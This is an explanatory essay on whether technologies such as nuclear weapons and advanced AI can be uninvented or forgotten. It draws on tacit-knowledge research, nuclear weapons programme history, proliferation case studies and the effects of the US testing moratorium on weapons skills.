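# Can advanced AI know-how ever be uninvented or forgotten?

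## What would it mean to uninvent or forget a technology?

A technology is uninvented when people could regain it only by reinventing much of it, because copying what remains would not be enough. The common view is that no important technology can be uninvented, and nuclear weapons are the standard example. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, cites a group of prominent American defence scholars who held that the discovery of the bomb, like that of fire, "lies behind us on the trajectory of history". People now say much the same of artificial intelligence (AI), including some of its critics. The programmer Alice Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, fears terrible harm from AI but still concludes that "we cannot uninvent it". The novelist Ewan Morrison (2025) disagrees with the enthusiasts who make this claim, and points to the electric taxis that ran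 in London in 1897, with batteries that central stations could swap in minutes.

The taxis left the streets, but nobody forgot what a battery or an electric motor was. Morrison and his opponents are therefore partly arguing about different things. A technology might count as "uninvented" because the objects, the written record or the skill has gone, or because people no longer know that the thing is possible. Some people also use the word for a technology that many engineers could still make but nobody does.

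### Five ways for a technology to go

Destroying the objects a technology produced may do little to remove the ability to make them again. South Africa built nuclear weapons and dismantled them in the early 1990s, but Carrigan (2007) notes in *Learning to build the bomb* that its nuclear energy and enrichment programmes stayed at the core of the country's economy. South Africa therefore kept an industry that could support new weapons.

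Explicit knowledge is harder to lose. It is whatever people have recorded in words, equations, diagrams or code, so that others can copy it without meeting its author. MacKenzie argues that, barring a social catastrophe, explicit knowledge cannot disappear if it is widely spread and well stored. Knowledge recorded only in a single report in a single safe meets neither condition and could still be lost.

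Skills, by contrast, decay without practice and die out if no new generation learns them from the old one. Industrial societies lost the Stone Age craft of knapping flint long ago. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered it, but they lacked sufficient instructions and had to work it out afresh. No one can be entirely sure whether they knap as their predecessors did or have created a new skill with similar results.

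Knowledge of feasibility, or knowing that something can be done, is much less than knowing how to do it, but it still helps. A group that has lost every drawing and every expert, but remembers that others once succeeded, does not have to wonder whether the task is possible. Past programmes also leave some idea of how hard the task was, and so of how many people and how much money to commit.

Relinquishment is giving up the use or production of a technology while still knowing how to make it. Thierry (2026), in a social media thread against the idea that AI is inevitable, gives the example of lasers designed to blind soldiers. China was marketing one in the 1990s, and in 1995 it agreed with the other major powers to ban them. Other ideas lose their backers. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* cites the physicist Edward Teller's proposal to melt Arctic ice with hydrogen bombs as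 an idea that survives only in libraries. Relinquishment involves no forgetting, so the claim that nobody can uninvent AI does not by itself mean that nobody can stop it.

### Knowledge that people cannot write down

The argument that a society could lose a modern technology rests on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people have not written down, and perhaps cannot, and that others learn mainly by working alongside them. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that we know some things we cannot tell. A cyclist, for example, can keep her balance without being able to say how, and can ride perfectly well even if her theory of how she does it is wrong.

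Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person relies on many small particulars, such as muscular movements or faint visual clues, while attending to the whole they make up. Attending to the particulars spoils the performance, as when a batsman misplays a stroke because he is looking at his bat instead of the ball. He thought intellectual skills had the same structure. Medical students, for example, read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they learn to recognise it at the bedside, under a teacher.

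Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill even though they cannot put all of it into words. Instructions always leave a gap, he said, which the pupil has to close by intelligent effort, and what the pupil discovers in doing so is the part the teacher could not tell. Four years later, in *The Tacit Dimension*, he summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell", the sentence most later writers quote.

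He also accepted that study can reduce how much of a skill is tacit. An observer with a camera can identify and describe some of the movements, although a learner must still find the knack of combining them. So some tacit knowledge is simply knowledge that nobody has written down yet. Carrigan describes Iranian engineers who had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but kept finding the machines destroyed. The technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and the traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. An instruction to wear fabric gloves is easy to write, but the engineers had to discover it by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks.

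Mackenzie and Spinardi built on this distinction in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, arguing that nuclear weapons depend partly on skills that could be lost when the designers who have them die.

### Collins and the laser builders

Much of the evidence that tacit knowledge matters in laboratories goes back to a small study by the British sociologist Harry Collins. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed the spread of a new kind of carbon dioxide laser. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser worked with gas at ordinary air pressure, when nobody else had run a gas laser at much above half that. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968, despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work, and kept it secret for two years. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.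 He interviewed members of all seven and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

The laser suited Collins's purpose because it was small and fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000 for the equipment, and anyone could tell whether it worked. Much had already been written about how to build it, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or taking in someone who had worked there.

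Half a century later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one thing the articles failed to convey. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. People working from a circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) was too high and the laser did not fire. People who had been to a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as the people there had.

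Written information could also mislead. One laboratory gave another equations for the curved shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which the second laboratory found impossible. Yet a third laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

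The study covers one device, a dozen laboratories and the first few years of a technique, when even the inventors did not fully understand what made it run. Collins did not claim that building the laser from published articles alone was impossible, and he noted that some group might reinvent it without reading anything. Part of the barrier was also reticence, since some of what the articles left out could have been written down. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that they published enough to show that they had done it, but never enough for anyone else to do it.

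Most of the British scientists first learned that the laser existed from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, months before the first journal article. They learned from the note that the laser could be built, but almost nothing about how to build it.

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not, because they want to keep it secret, do not realise that others lack it, or have never noticed it themselves. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as a cyclist's balance, lies in the trained body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the sense of what counts as a proper use of a word, belongs to a community. Taber (2013), reviewing the book that set out this division, explains that in Collins's view individuals draw on knowledge that is really located in society.

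Laboratories struggle to pass on some craft knowledge without exchanging staff, and Taber treats this knowledge as collective. The capacitor wire example suggests that this is too simple. Once somebody had noticed that the wire's length mattered, they could tell others in a single sentence, so that knowledge was relational. Relational knowledge can survive in careful notes if someone thinks to write it down. Somatic skill survives only if people keep practising it, and collective knowledge only if there is a living community for newcomers to join. Sundaresan (2026) makes the same distinction in *Hivemind*, a proposal for AI assistants that share what they learn from their users' work. It says the shared records can begin to approximate relational knowledge but cannot capture the other two kinds.

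### Forgetting as a matter of degree

Few of these losses are total, so asking how long a technology would take to recover is more useful than asking whether it could be forgotten. Reconstitution time is how long a determined, well-funded group would need to regain a lost capability from what is left. Someone who had already built the simplest version of Collins's laser could make another in a few days. Groups without that experience needed repeated visits and calls, and Collins estimated that trouble with the electrodes alone delayed one of them by perhaps six months.

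Uninvention lies at the far end of this scale, where regaining a technology takes about as long as inventing it did. MacKenzie thought that tacit knowledge of bomb design might vanish after a gap of, say, two generations, and saw no reason why people should then acquire it more easily than the first time. The arms-control analyst Christopher Ford, in a passage that appears in Foreign Policy in Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, warned former nuclear powers that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence. But MacKenzie also listed things that would shorten the work. People trying again would know roughly how difficult the task was, could borrow skills from neighbouring fields such as civilian nuclear power, and might settle for something cruder than the original, made by a simpler route.

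When a society first relinquishes a technology, the reconstitution time is close to zero. It can lengthen as people retire and factories close, bringing the society closer to having to reinvent the technology. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats this change as something policy can promote. He describes disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, which includes the erosion of tacit knowledge. He also writes of maximising irreversibility, which treats it as a matter of degree.

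### What AI capability consists of

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, images or sound as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many stages, and produces a result. In a language model, the result is a prediction of the next fragment of text. The prediction depends on the model's weights, which are billions or more numbers learned in training. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. A training program gives the model a piece of data, measures the error in its prediction, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on chosen examples and on tasks with graded results, so that it follows instructions and solves problems.

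This arithmetic needs compute, the processing power used to train or run models, which comes from thousands of specialised chips working together. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, described the hypothesis behind the past several years of progress, that relatively simple algorithms get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when given more computation and data. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

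Once training ends, a model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model. Many developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, while others publish them for download as open-weight models. Weights don't fit neatly into either explicit or tacit knowledge, because they can be copied as exactly as any document but contain no instructions for making another model. A group that has only the weights is like a laboratory that owns a working laser but has never built one, except that the group can copy its model as often as it likes.

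Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* opens by listing what a country would need to build a nuclear weapon, including fissile material, physicists and chemists, processing plants, computing power, money, and institutions able to run a large construction project. AI capability divides similarly into six layers.

| Layer | What it is made of | Who holds it | Can people copy it at almost no cost? |
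|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Methods for designing and training models, and the reasons why they work | Anyone with the papers and textbooks; companies, for methods they keep secret | Yes, once someone has written them down |
| Code | Programs that prepare data and that train and run models | The public, for open-source software; companies, for their own | Yes |
| Training data | Text, images, recordings, worked examples, graded tasks | Web archives, publishers, AI companies and their suppliers | Yes, apart from the cost of storing very large collections |
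| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training | The developer; for open-weight models, everyone who has downloaded them | Yes |
| Skilled people | Researchers, engineers and technicians, with their tacit knowledge | Companies, universities and governments employ them; the skill stays with the person | No; newcomers have to learn it, mostly on the job |
| Chips | Processors, and the factories and machines that make them | Chip designers and manufacturers; owners of data centres | No; each chip takes materials and factory time |

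The layers depend on one another, so the reconstitution time of the whole varies with which layers survive as well as which are lost. Weights are produced from the other five layers, so a group that still had the ideas, code, data, people and chips could train a new model, and would lose roughly the time that training took. When several layers are lost, the total also depends on whether they can be rebuilt at the same time. Suppose one would take two years to rebuild and another five. A group that can work on both at once needs five years, but it needs seven if one must be ready before work on the other can begin, as chips must be before training.

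## What do nuclear weapons programmes show about knowledge that dies with its holders?

Sociologists have developed the case for uninvention most fully for nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if design work stopped and the designers' skills died with them, the world would have uninvented the bomb in an important but qualified sense.

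They accepted that much of the explicit knowledge is permanently public. The US government published a fairly detailed history of its wartime bomb project, the Smyth Report, in 1945, and by the late 1980s even a coffee-table book could discuss the design of hydrogen bombs. So they asked whether such knowledge is enough to build a weapon, and studied the wartime project, interviews with designers, and the records of the countries that followed.

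### The wartime project

An atomic bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction that splits atoms of uranium or plutonium, and it explodes only if enough of the material comes together very quickly. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of the material into another, while an implosion bomb squeezes a core with surrounding explosives. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber explained the idea in five lectures to the first recruits at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that the US government had set up to design the weapon. Many measurements were still missing, but the physicists already had the concept and were fairly sure how destructive the bomb would be.

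Several physicists expected the atomic bomb to be simple to build once they had the nuclear material. Edward Teller recalled that a fellow physicist, Eugene Wigner, had advised him not to join the Los Alamos laboratory, because once there was enough plutonium it would be "easy and obvious" how to put a bomb together. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

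Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but most of the surprises were practical. The physicists had thought they could get a suitable gun from the military, but no existing gun was both fast enough and small and light enough for a bomber to carry, so they had to design their own. Then, in the spring of 1944, they found that plutonium from reactors gave off far more stray neutrons than the tiny laboratory samples they had studied. In a gun-type bomb these neutrons would start the reaction too early, so the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun that July.

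Los Alamos turned to implosion, which depended on fluid dynamics and precisely shaped explosives. Few of the physicists knew much about either. Their calculations were too formal to help much until Geoffrey Taylor, an experienced British specialist in fluid dynamics, supplied simple intuitive arguments. No earlier use of explosives had required such precision, and the staff had to learn how to mould them without cracks or bubbles. In eighteen months they used more than 20,000 explosive castings in tests and rejected many more. By the end, Los Alamos no longer resembled a university physics department. Each recruit had a narrow task, and building the bomb required specialists across a large organisation to work together, a skill that the sociologist Benjamin Sims later called transactional knowledge.

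This history shows that nuclear physics alone was not enough to build a bomb in 1943. It is harder to establish whether the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that it might have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They thought the evidence favoured tacit knowledge, but called that conclusion tentative because historians had not studied the project with this question in mind. Some of what Los Alamos learned with great difficulty is certainly explicit now, such as the rate at which reactor plutonium emits neutrons, which caused the laboratory's worst crisis but can be written down as a number.

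### What the designers said

By the late 1980s American designers had decades of results behind them. Their computer programs, which they called codes, were 100,000 to a million lines long, and some designers found the job so routine that they called it dull. If skill could be turned into explicit knowledge, we would expect that to have happened here. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, most of them from Los Alamos or Livermore, the second American laboratory, opened in California in 1952.

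The designers said that the codes could not replace judgment. Every code left out some of the physics and approximated the rest, so the designers adjusted it to match the results of nuclear tests. They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. A code could also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Instruments inside the bomb would have stopped it working, so a test mostly showed the designers the combined result of everything that had happened in a very short time. Several models might fit that result, and one of them might fail badly on the next design.

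Experienced designers therefore relied on a feel for which parts of a code to trust and how much it mattered that a weapon had aged or that a factory had made a part slightly differently. One of them tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but could not.

Newcomers learned weapon design by working with senior designers, who reviewed their calculations. Even a recruit with a background in the relevant physics took about five years to become useful, and full training could take ten. One interviewee counted about 80 good designers in the country at the peak, around 1976, and about 50 by the late 1980s. Another put the later figure nearer 70. If no one had replaced these designers as they retired, nearly all of them would have been gone within a generation.

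The factories also depended on unwritten skill. The written specifications were never complete, and production workers learned to fill the gaps. For one warhead, workers had to strip all the oxide from a metal surface before bonding another metal to it, and the human eye judged the result better than any instrument the laboratory tried. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, factory staff often had to ask a designer whether it mattered. Livermore's designers were answering 150 to 200 such questions a month for each weapon system.

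These witnesses had a stake in the matter, because governments were moving towards a ban on nuclear tests and designers who opposed it could argue that judgment would decay without testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment. The laboratories' computer specialists did not deny it either, though they might have been expected to defend the codes.

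That reply answers the charge of bias fairly well, but almost all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons, whose designers had cut weight and special material so far that small changes could ruin the performance. The designers described the physics of larger, simpler bombs as forgiving, so their testimony is better evidence about what it takes to maintain a modern arsenal than about what a country needs to build its first bomb.

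### Countries that tried to copy

The spread of nuclear weapons is more direct evidence about first bombs. If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with the materials and a good description of a working bomb should have been able to copy it quickly. If tacit knowledge mattered, the country would have to recreate that knowledge, and might end up with a somewhat different weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled these dates for the first five nuclear powers.

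| Country | Work began | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Further years taken | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 | No sign of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | 1967 | 3 | No sign of it |

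The Soviet team had documents from the American bomb project but not the people who had built the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked at Los Alamos as part of a British mission, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American implosion bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received them in the second half of 1945. His group already had its own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. Officials asked Khariton why he needed as many as 70 people for the new design centre, and in the end he needed many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The engineering was harder for them than the physics, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to lead the engineering work.

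The documents still saved time. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, put the gain at between one and two years in a 1950 newspaper interview, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) quotes a similar estimate of one or two years at most from Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had worked on the bomb. He added that Soviet workers still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium themselves. The historian David Holloway estimated the gain at months or even years, in a book summarised by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). If Dean and Flerov were right, the Soviet Union would have needed five or six years without Fuchs instead of four, so an excellent set of documents cut the time by between a fifth and a third.

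Britain had documents and more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as members of its mission. After the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. They could list the bomb's components clearly but knew much less about how to make them. None of them knew, for example, how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium. An early plan had allowed fewer than 400 staff for all of Britain's atomic research, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone. The British bomb was not an exact copy, because they changed its centre for fear that the original might go off by accident during assembly in flight. Missing skill was not the only cause of the delay, as Britain also had less money for making plutonium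 and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff.

China had no one with direct experience of a successful design. The Soviet weapons experts who came to advise were so guarded that their Chinese colleagues remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When they left in 1960, they shredded their papers so poorly that the Chinese could still read useful data on implosion. As in France, most of the obstacles were engineering problems.

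All these countries were building an industry to produce plutonium or enriched uranium while they designed the weapon. The American reactor site at Hanford alone employed 45,000 construction workers at its peak. For this reason, MacKenzie and Spinardi warned against using the dates to estimate how long bomb design takes to learn.

Livermore comes closer to separating the two tasks, because it could use the American stock of material and read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed so badly that one left the tower under the bomb standing. Its first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. But the failures were partly due to Livermore's ambition, since it had chosen to build something different from the Los Alamos bombs, using an untried material.

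Pakistan may be the clearer case. American officials said that China had given it the complete design of a successfully tested bomb, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master implosion. Dennis cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If both accounts are true, Pakistan had the design and some of the material, and largely lacked the ability to build the bomb. The evidence, though, comes from officials and journalists describing a secret programme.

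Two facts count against a strong version of the thesis. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could discover, every country's first test succeeded, even when nobody on the team had built a bomb before. Three of the four countries that developed the hydrogen bomb after the United States also moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge probably matters more for a country's first atomic bomb than for what comes after it.

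### Iraq and the limits of buying equipment

Tacit knowledge can also become less important when someone builds it into a machine. Dennis cites the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a standard machine. Likewise, by the 1980s a country that wanted a bomb could buy computers, furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras that the early programmes had to build or do without.

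Iraq tried this on a large scale, and inspectors examined its programme in unusual detail after the 1991 Gulf War. The government had spent heavily since the 1970s, collected the published literature thoroughly, and bought equipment from companies in at least seven countries, but it had no bomb. Its designers had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, without settling on a practical one. The version they were considering was so close to a chain reaction that a fire or a minor knock might have set it off. According to one assessment that MacKenzie and Spinardi cite, the programme's main weakness was a lack of skilled personnel, both for enriching uranium and for designing the weapon.

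Iraq also lost the reactor that was probably meant to supply its plutonium when Israel bombed it in 1981, which left it with the harder task of enriching uranium. Some political scientists give more weight to how the state was run than to what its engineers could do. In her book on Iraq and Libya, as summarised by VCDNP (2017), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that neither ruler made the bomb his top priority and that both had weakened the institutions they needed. According to CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Saddam Hussein fragmented the Iraqi state, while Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's. Braut-Hegghammer also thinks Iraq might have succeeded during the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. On that view, its engineers were learning what they needed until the war stopped them.

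The wider record fits either explanation. All the dedicated bomb projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by the early 2010s, and those took about seventeen years. Programmes therefore became slower even as explicit knowledge spread and equipment improved, which counts against the view that published information is the main thing a country needs. But bad management could produce the same slowdown, and Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, treats success as a matter of politics as much as of engineering. The two explanations overlap, since engineers in a badly run organisation also find it harder to pass on what they know.

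Iraq's later experience bears more directly on forgetting. Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991 but wanted to keep the expertise. His government moved many of the scientists to related work in military industry, stopped them from leaving the country, and later raised their pay. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, found in *Regime Strategic Intent* that the programme's "intellectual capital decayed" all the same. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the team's head, Charles Duelfer, told senators that the time Iraq would have needed to build a bomb had tended to increase throughout the years of sanctions. This reconstitution time grew within twelve years, while most of the experts were presumably still alive. Some of the growth must have come from the loss of equipment and the sanctions on replacing it, and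 the Survey Group's key findings do not separate these from the loss of skill.

### What would make rebuilding easier

Past programmes also help to judge the three things that MacKenzie thought would shorten the work of rebuilding.

The knowledge that a bomb is feasible would be extremely hard to lose, since people would have to stop believing that Hiroshima happened. Before 1945 the French, German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was practical enough to justify the cost. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union immediately turned a modest research effort into a top-priority programme. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the belief in France that only a superpower could afford the attempt, and China's in 1964 showed developing countries that they might manage it too. Later teams also knew which approaches had worked. The Soviet team could concentrate on plutonium, whereas the Americans had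 paid for both plutonium and uranium because either might have failed. Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was feasible may also explain part of the speed with which later countries built one. The Americans had been held back by doubts about whether early designs could work, and nobody who came later had reason to share those doubts.

Weapons programmes can also draw on knowledge from related industries. Engineers who design power reactors learn how neutrons behave in uranium and plutonium, and how to handle and machine those metals. People who work with shaped explosive charges, for anti-tank weapons or mining, have some of the skills that implosion requires. Carrigan found that countries with successful programmes almost never hired foreign weapons experts. Instead, they sent their own scientists abroad, often to train in peaceful nuclear work, and then brought them home. For example, five South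 African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Closing every weapons laboratory would therefore leave much useful tacit knowledge in civilian hands.

The known programmes may also all have been more elaborate than necessary. Each was meant to produce an arsenal that could be improved, and the nuclear material was so expensive that there was little reason to economise on design. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a group that had obtained the material could make a crude bomb with ordinary equipment. He later put his name to a more cautious assessment that stressed how much skill such a group would need. Nobody is known to have tried, so MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule it out.

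### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore had already run an experiment that seems to support Taylor's earlier view. It was meant to show how easily the next country, the "Nth", could become a nuclear power. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes how the laboratory asked a few physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a credible nuclear explosive from unclassified sources. Three men with recent doctorates worked on it between 1964 and 1967, mostly part-time, for a total of about three person-years. One of them, David Dobson, had never taken a course in nuclear physics. They could have designed a gun-type bomb much sooner but chose implosion, partly because it was the more interesting problem.

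Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that after the three students finished, a weapons designer told them their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the one at Hiroshima. The article concludes that the real barrier is access to uranium or plutonium, not scientific know-how. Oppenheimer had first estimated that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems, which looks less naive given that three did so twenty years later with a better library.

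But they solved them only on paper. Under the rules, they were to assume that any material could be made into any shape. This was meant to keep out manufacturing and procurement, the tasks that had swollen the staff at Los Alamos and delayed the British. When the three men wanted an experiment done, they described it in writing, and senior Livermore staff replied with the result, standing in for the support groups that a real country would have to train. The final test was also hypothetical. Two Livermore physicists who checked the design with the laboratory's own codes got different figures from the team's, and thought the team's confidence in the predicted size of the explosion was unwarranted. The designers interviewed by MacKenzie and Spinardi said that learning to predict such things took years of testing.

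In some ways the three worked under harder conditions than a real programme would, because they could not discuss their ideas with experienced colleagues and lost a lot of time wording their requests. But they could read two decades of research on explosives and reactors that had not existed in 1943, and they knew from the start that a bomb could be built, which Dobson later called their big advantage over the wartime scientists. The team wrote that its part of the experiment did not include judging how hard the whole task would be for a country.

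The experiment therefore narrows MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim without refuting it. Capable physicists can apparently produce a plausible bomb design from the public literature in a few years, with little tacit knowledge of weapons. Neither the experiment nor the history of the early programmes suggests that they could also build the bomb from the public literature with so little tacit knowledge.

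### Friction

MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a machine without stopping it. Dennis reaches much the same view and expects a programme that lacks this knowledge to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The delay could matter a great deal if other countries were watching, because they might discover the work before it was finished.

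This difficulty alone would not keep the world free of nuclear weapons. People trying again would know that a bomb was possible, could draw on related skills and might manage with a crude design. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore thought that uninvention would also require strict control of uranium and plutonium, and governments that no longer wanted the bomb. They cited the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who held that nuclear weapons will stop spreading only if nations become convinced that they are safer without them. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubted that argument alone would convince nations of this. Inventors usually have to give people new goals and build new groups with an interest in the technology, and the two expected that anyone trying to uninvent a technology would have to do the same.

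## What has happened to weapons skills since nuclear testing stopped?

On 23 September 1992, a Los Alamos team set off a device called Divider under the Nevada desert. It was the last American nuclear test before a moratorium, which Congress had voted for that summer and the Clinton administration extended indefinitely in 1995. The halt is a natural experiment on the uninvention thesis. If designers' judgment depends on tests, as MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews suggested, it should have faded as those who had taken part in them retired.

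The halt in nuclear testing is an imperfect experiment in whether weapons skills fade, because the government has spent billions of dollars a year trying to preserve them. Only a nuclear test would show directly whether the designers' judgment is still good, so the evidence is indirect. Some of the best of it comes from factories that had to remake things they had stopped making.

### Keeping judgment alive without tests

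The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* gives the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson's account of how testing came to be replaced. The moratorium allowed up to fifteen more tests. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, asked the directors of the weapons laboratories to explain why they needed them, and also invited three physicists who favoured a test ban. Gusterson, who began fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, interviewed ten people who were at the meeting, and all agreed it went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as before.

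The programme that followed, stockpile stewardship, began with a budget of $4.5 billion a year, which had passed $8 billion by about 2015. It paid for supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions, a machine at Los Alamos for studying implosion, and the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, then the world's most powerful laser. The laboratories also carried on underground experiments with plutonium that stopped short of a nuclear explosion.

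During the Cold War, the laboratories designed weapons, tested them and sent them for production. Under stewardship, they inspect existing weapons for signs of ageing, work out whether the changes matter, and refurbish the weapons if necessary. Every year they must certify that each type would still work. Senior managers told Gusterson that this certification ultimately depends on expert judgment, and that stewardship builds and tests that judgment as nuclear tests used to.

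The claim is plausible, because the new experiments can prove designers wrong. In 2012 the Department of Energy complained that shots at the National Ignition Facility were not producing the energy the codes had predicted. The facility's former director had expected ignition, when a shot gives out more energy than the laser puts in, by the end of that year. Livermore reached it in December 2022. But a laser shot tests a designer's grasp of only some of the physics in a weapon.

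Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer who had argued for a test ban, wanted to simply replace ageing weapons with identical copies of designs that had already passed their tests. Under stewardship, each refurbishment changes the weapons a little, so their reliability depends more on the people who approve the changes. A senior designer told Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a code was like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of his own good judgment.

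### The younger designers

The anthropologist Laura McNamara spent six years at Los Alamos, starting in 1997, as she recounts in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006). In the years before she arrived, from 1993 to 1996, the laboratory hired about 115 scientists and engineers, while more than 400 left. Weapons engineers joked to her that they were dinosaurs, and one asked how anthropologists save a dying culture.

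The laboratories tried to save weapons knowledge by scanning documents and filming veterans as they talked through old projects. McNamara doubted that this would achieve much, because a record made during the preparations for a test loses much of its meaning once nobody is preparing tests. She watched one retired scientist annotate measurements from a 1980s test. He explained that many things could have affected the quality of the data, and a reader who had never worked on a test might not know to allow for them. Los Alamos is still trying to keep records, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to preserving weapons knowledge.

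The training impressed her more. In the late 1990s, mid-career and senior designers at Los Alamos set up a two-year classified course for newcomers, who had to write a thesis and defend it before experienced designers. The teachers mixed technical lessons with stories of failed tests and unexpected successes. One student, who had done a doctorate in high-energy physics, worked closely with two of the laboratory's most respected designers. He told her that "there's a lore to doing things" and that he was learning it.

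McNamara concluded that the weapons community was successfully reproducing itself, though its expertise might change a great deal. She thought the main reason was political. The government still wanted nuclear weapons and paid people to work on them, so newcomers had a reason to learn what the veterans knew. Gusterson found something similar at Livermore, where designers had once earned their colleagues' trust through nuclear tests. The stockpile stewardship program had given the laboratory new forms of apprenticeship and new ways to rank people's judgment.

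Both anthropologists could see that young designers were learning from old ones, but not whether they had learned enough. A senior designer at Los Alamos told McNamara that his generation had been certified as experts through nuclear tests, and that he did not know who would certify their replacements. Gusterson also noted that within a decade Livermore went from insisting that tests were essential to insisting that they were not. The laboratory had an interest in each position at the time.

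### The skill of testing

Skills that stewardship did not use fared much worse. McNamara found that the physicists who had designed instruments for underground tests were recruiting few successors. By 2000 the average age of technical staff in their division was 49, and most members of one of its groups had retired in four years.

The government had meant to keep the ability to test. In 1993 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to stay ready to carry out an underground test within 24 to 36 months of a decision. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired experts they could call back. In 2017 the department still thought it could carry out a simple test in six to ten months if the government waived some of the usual procedures.

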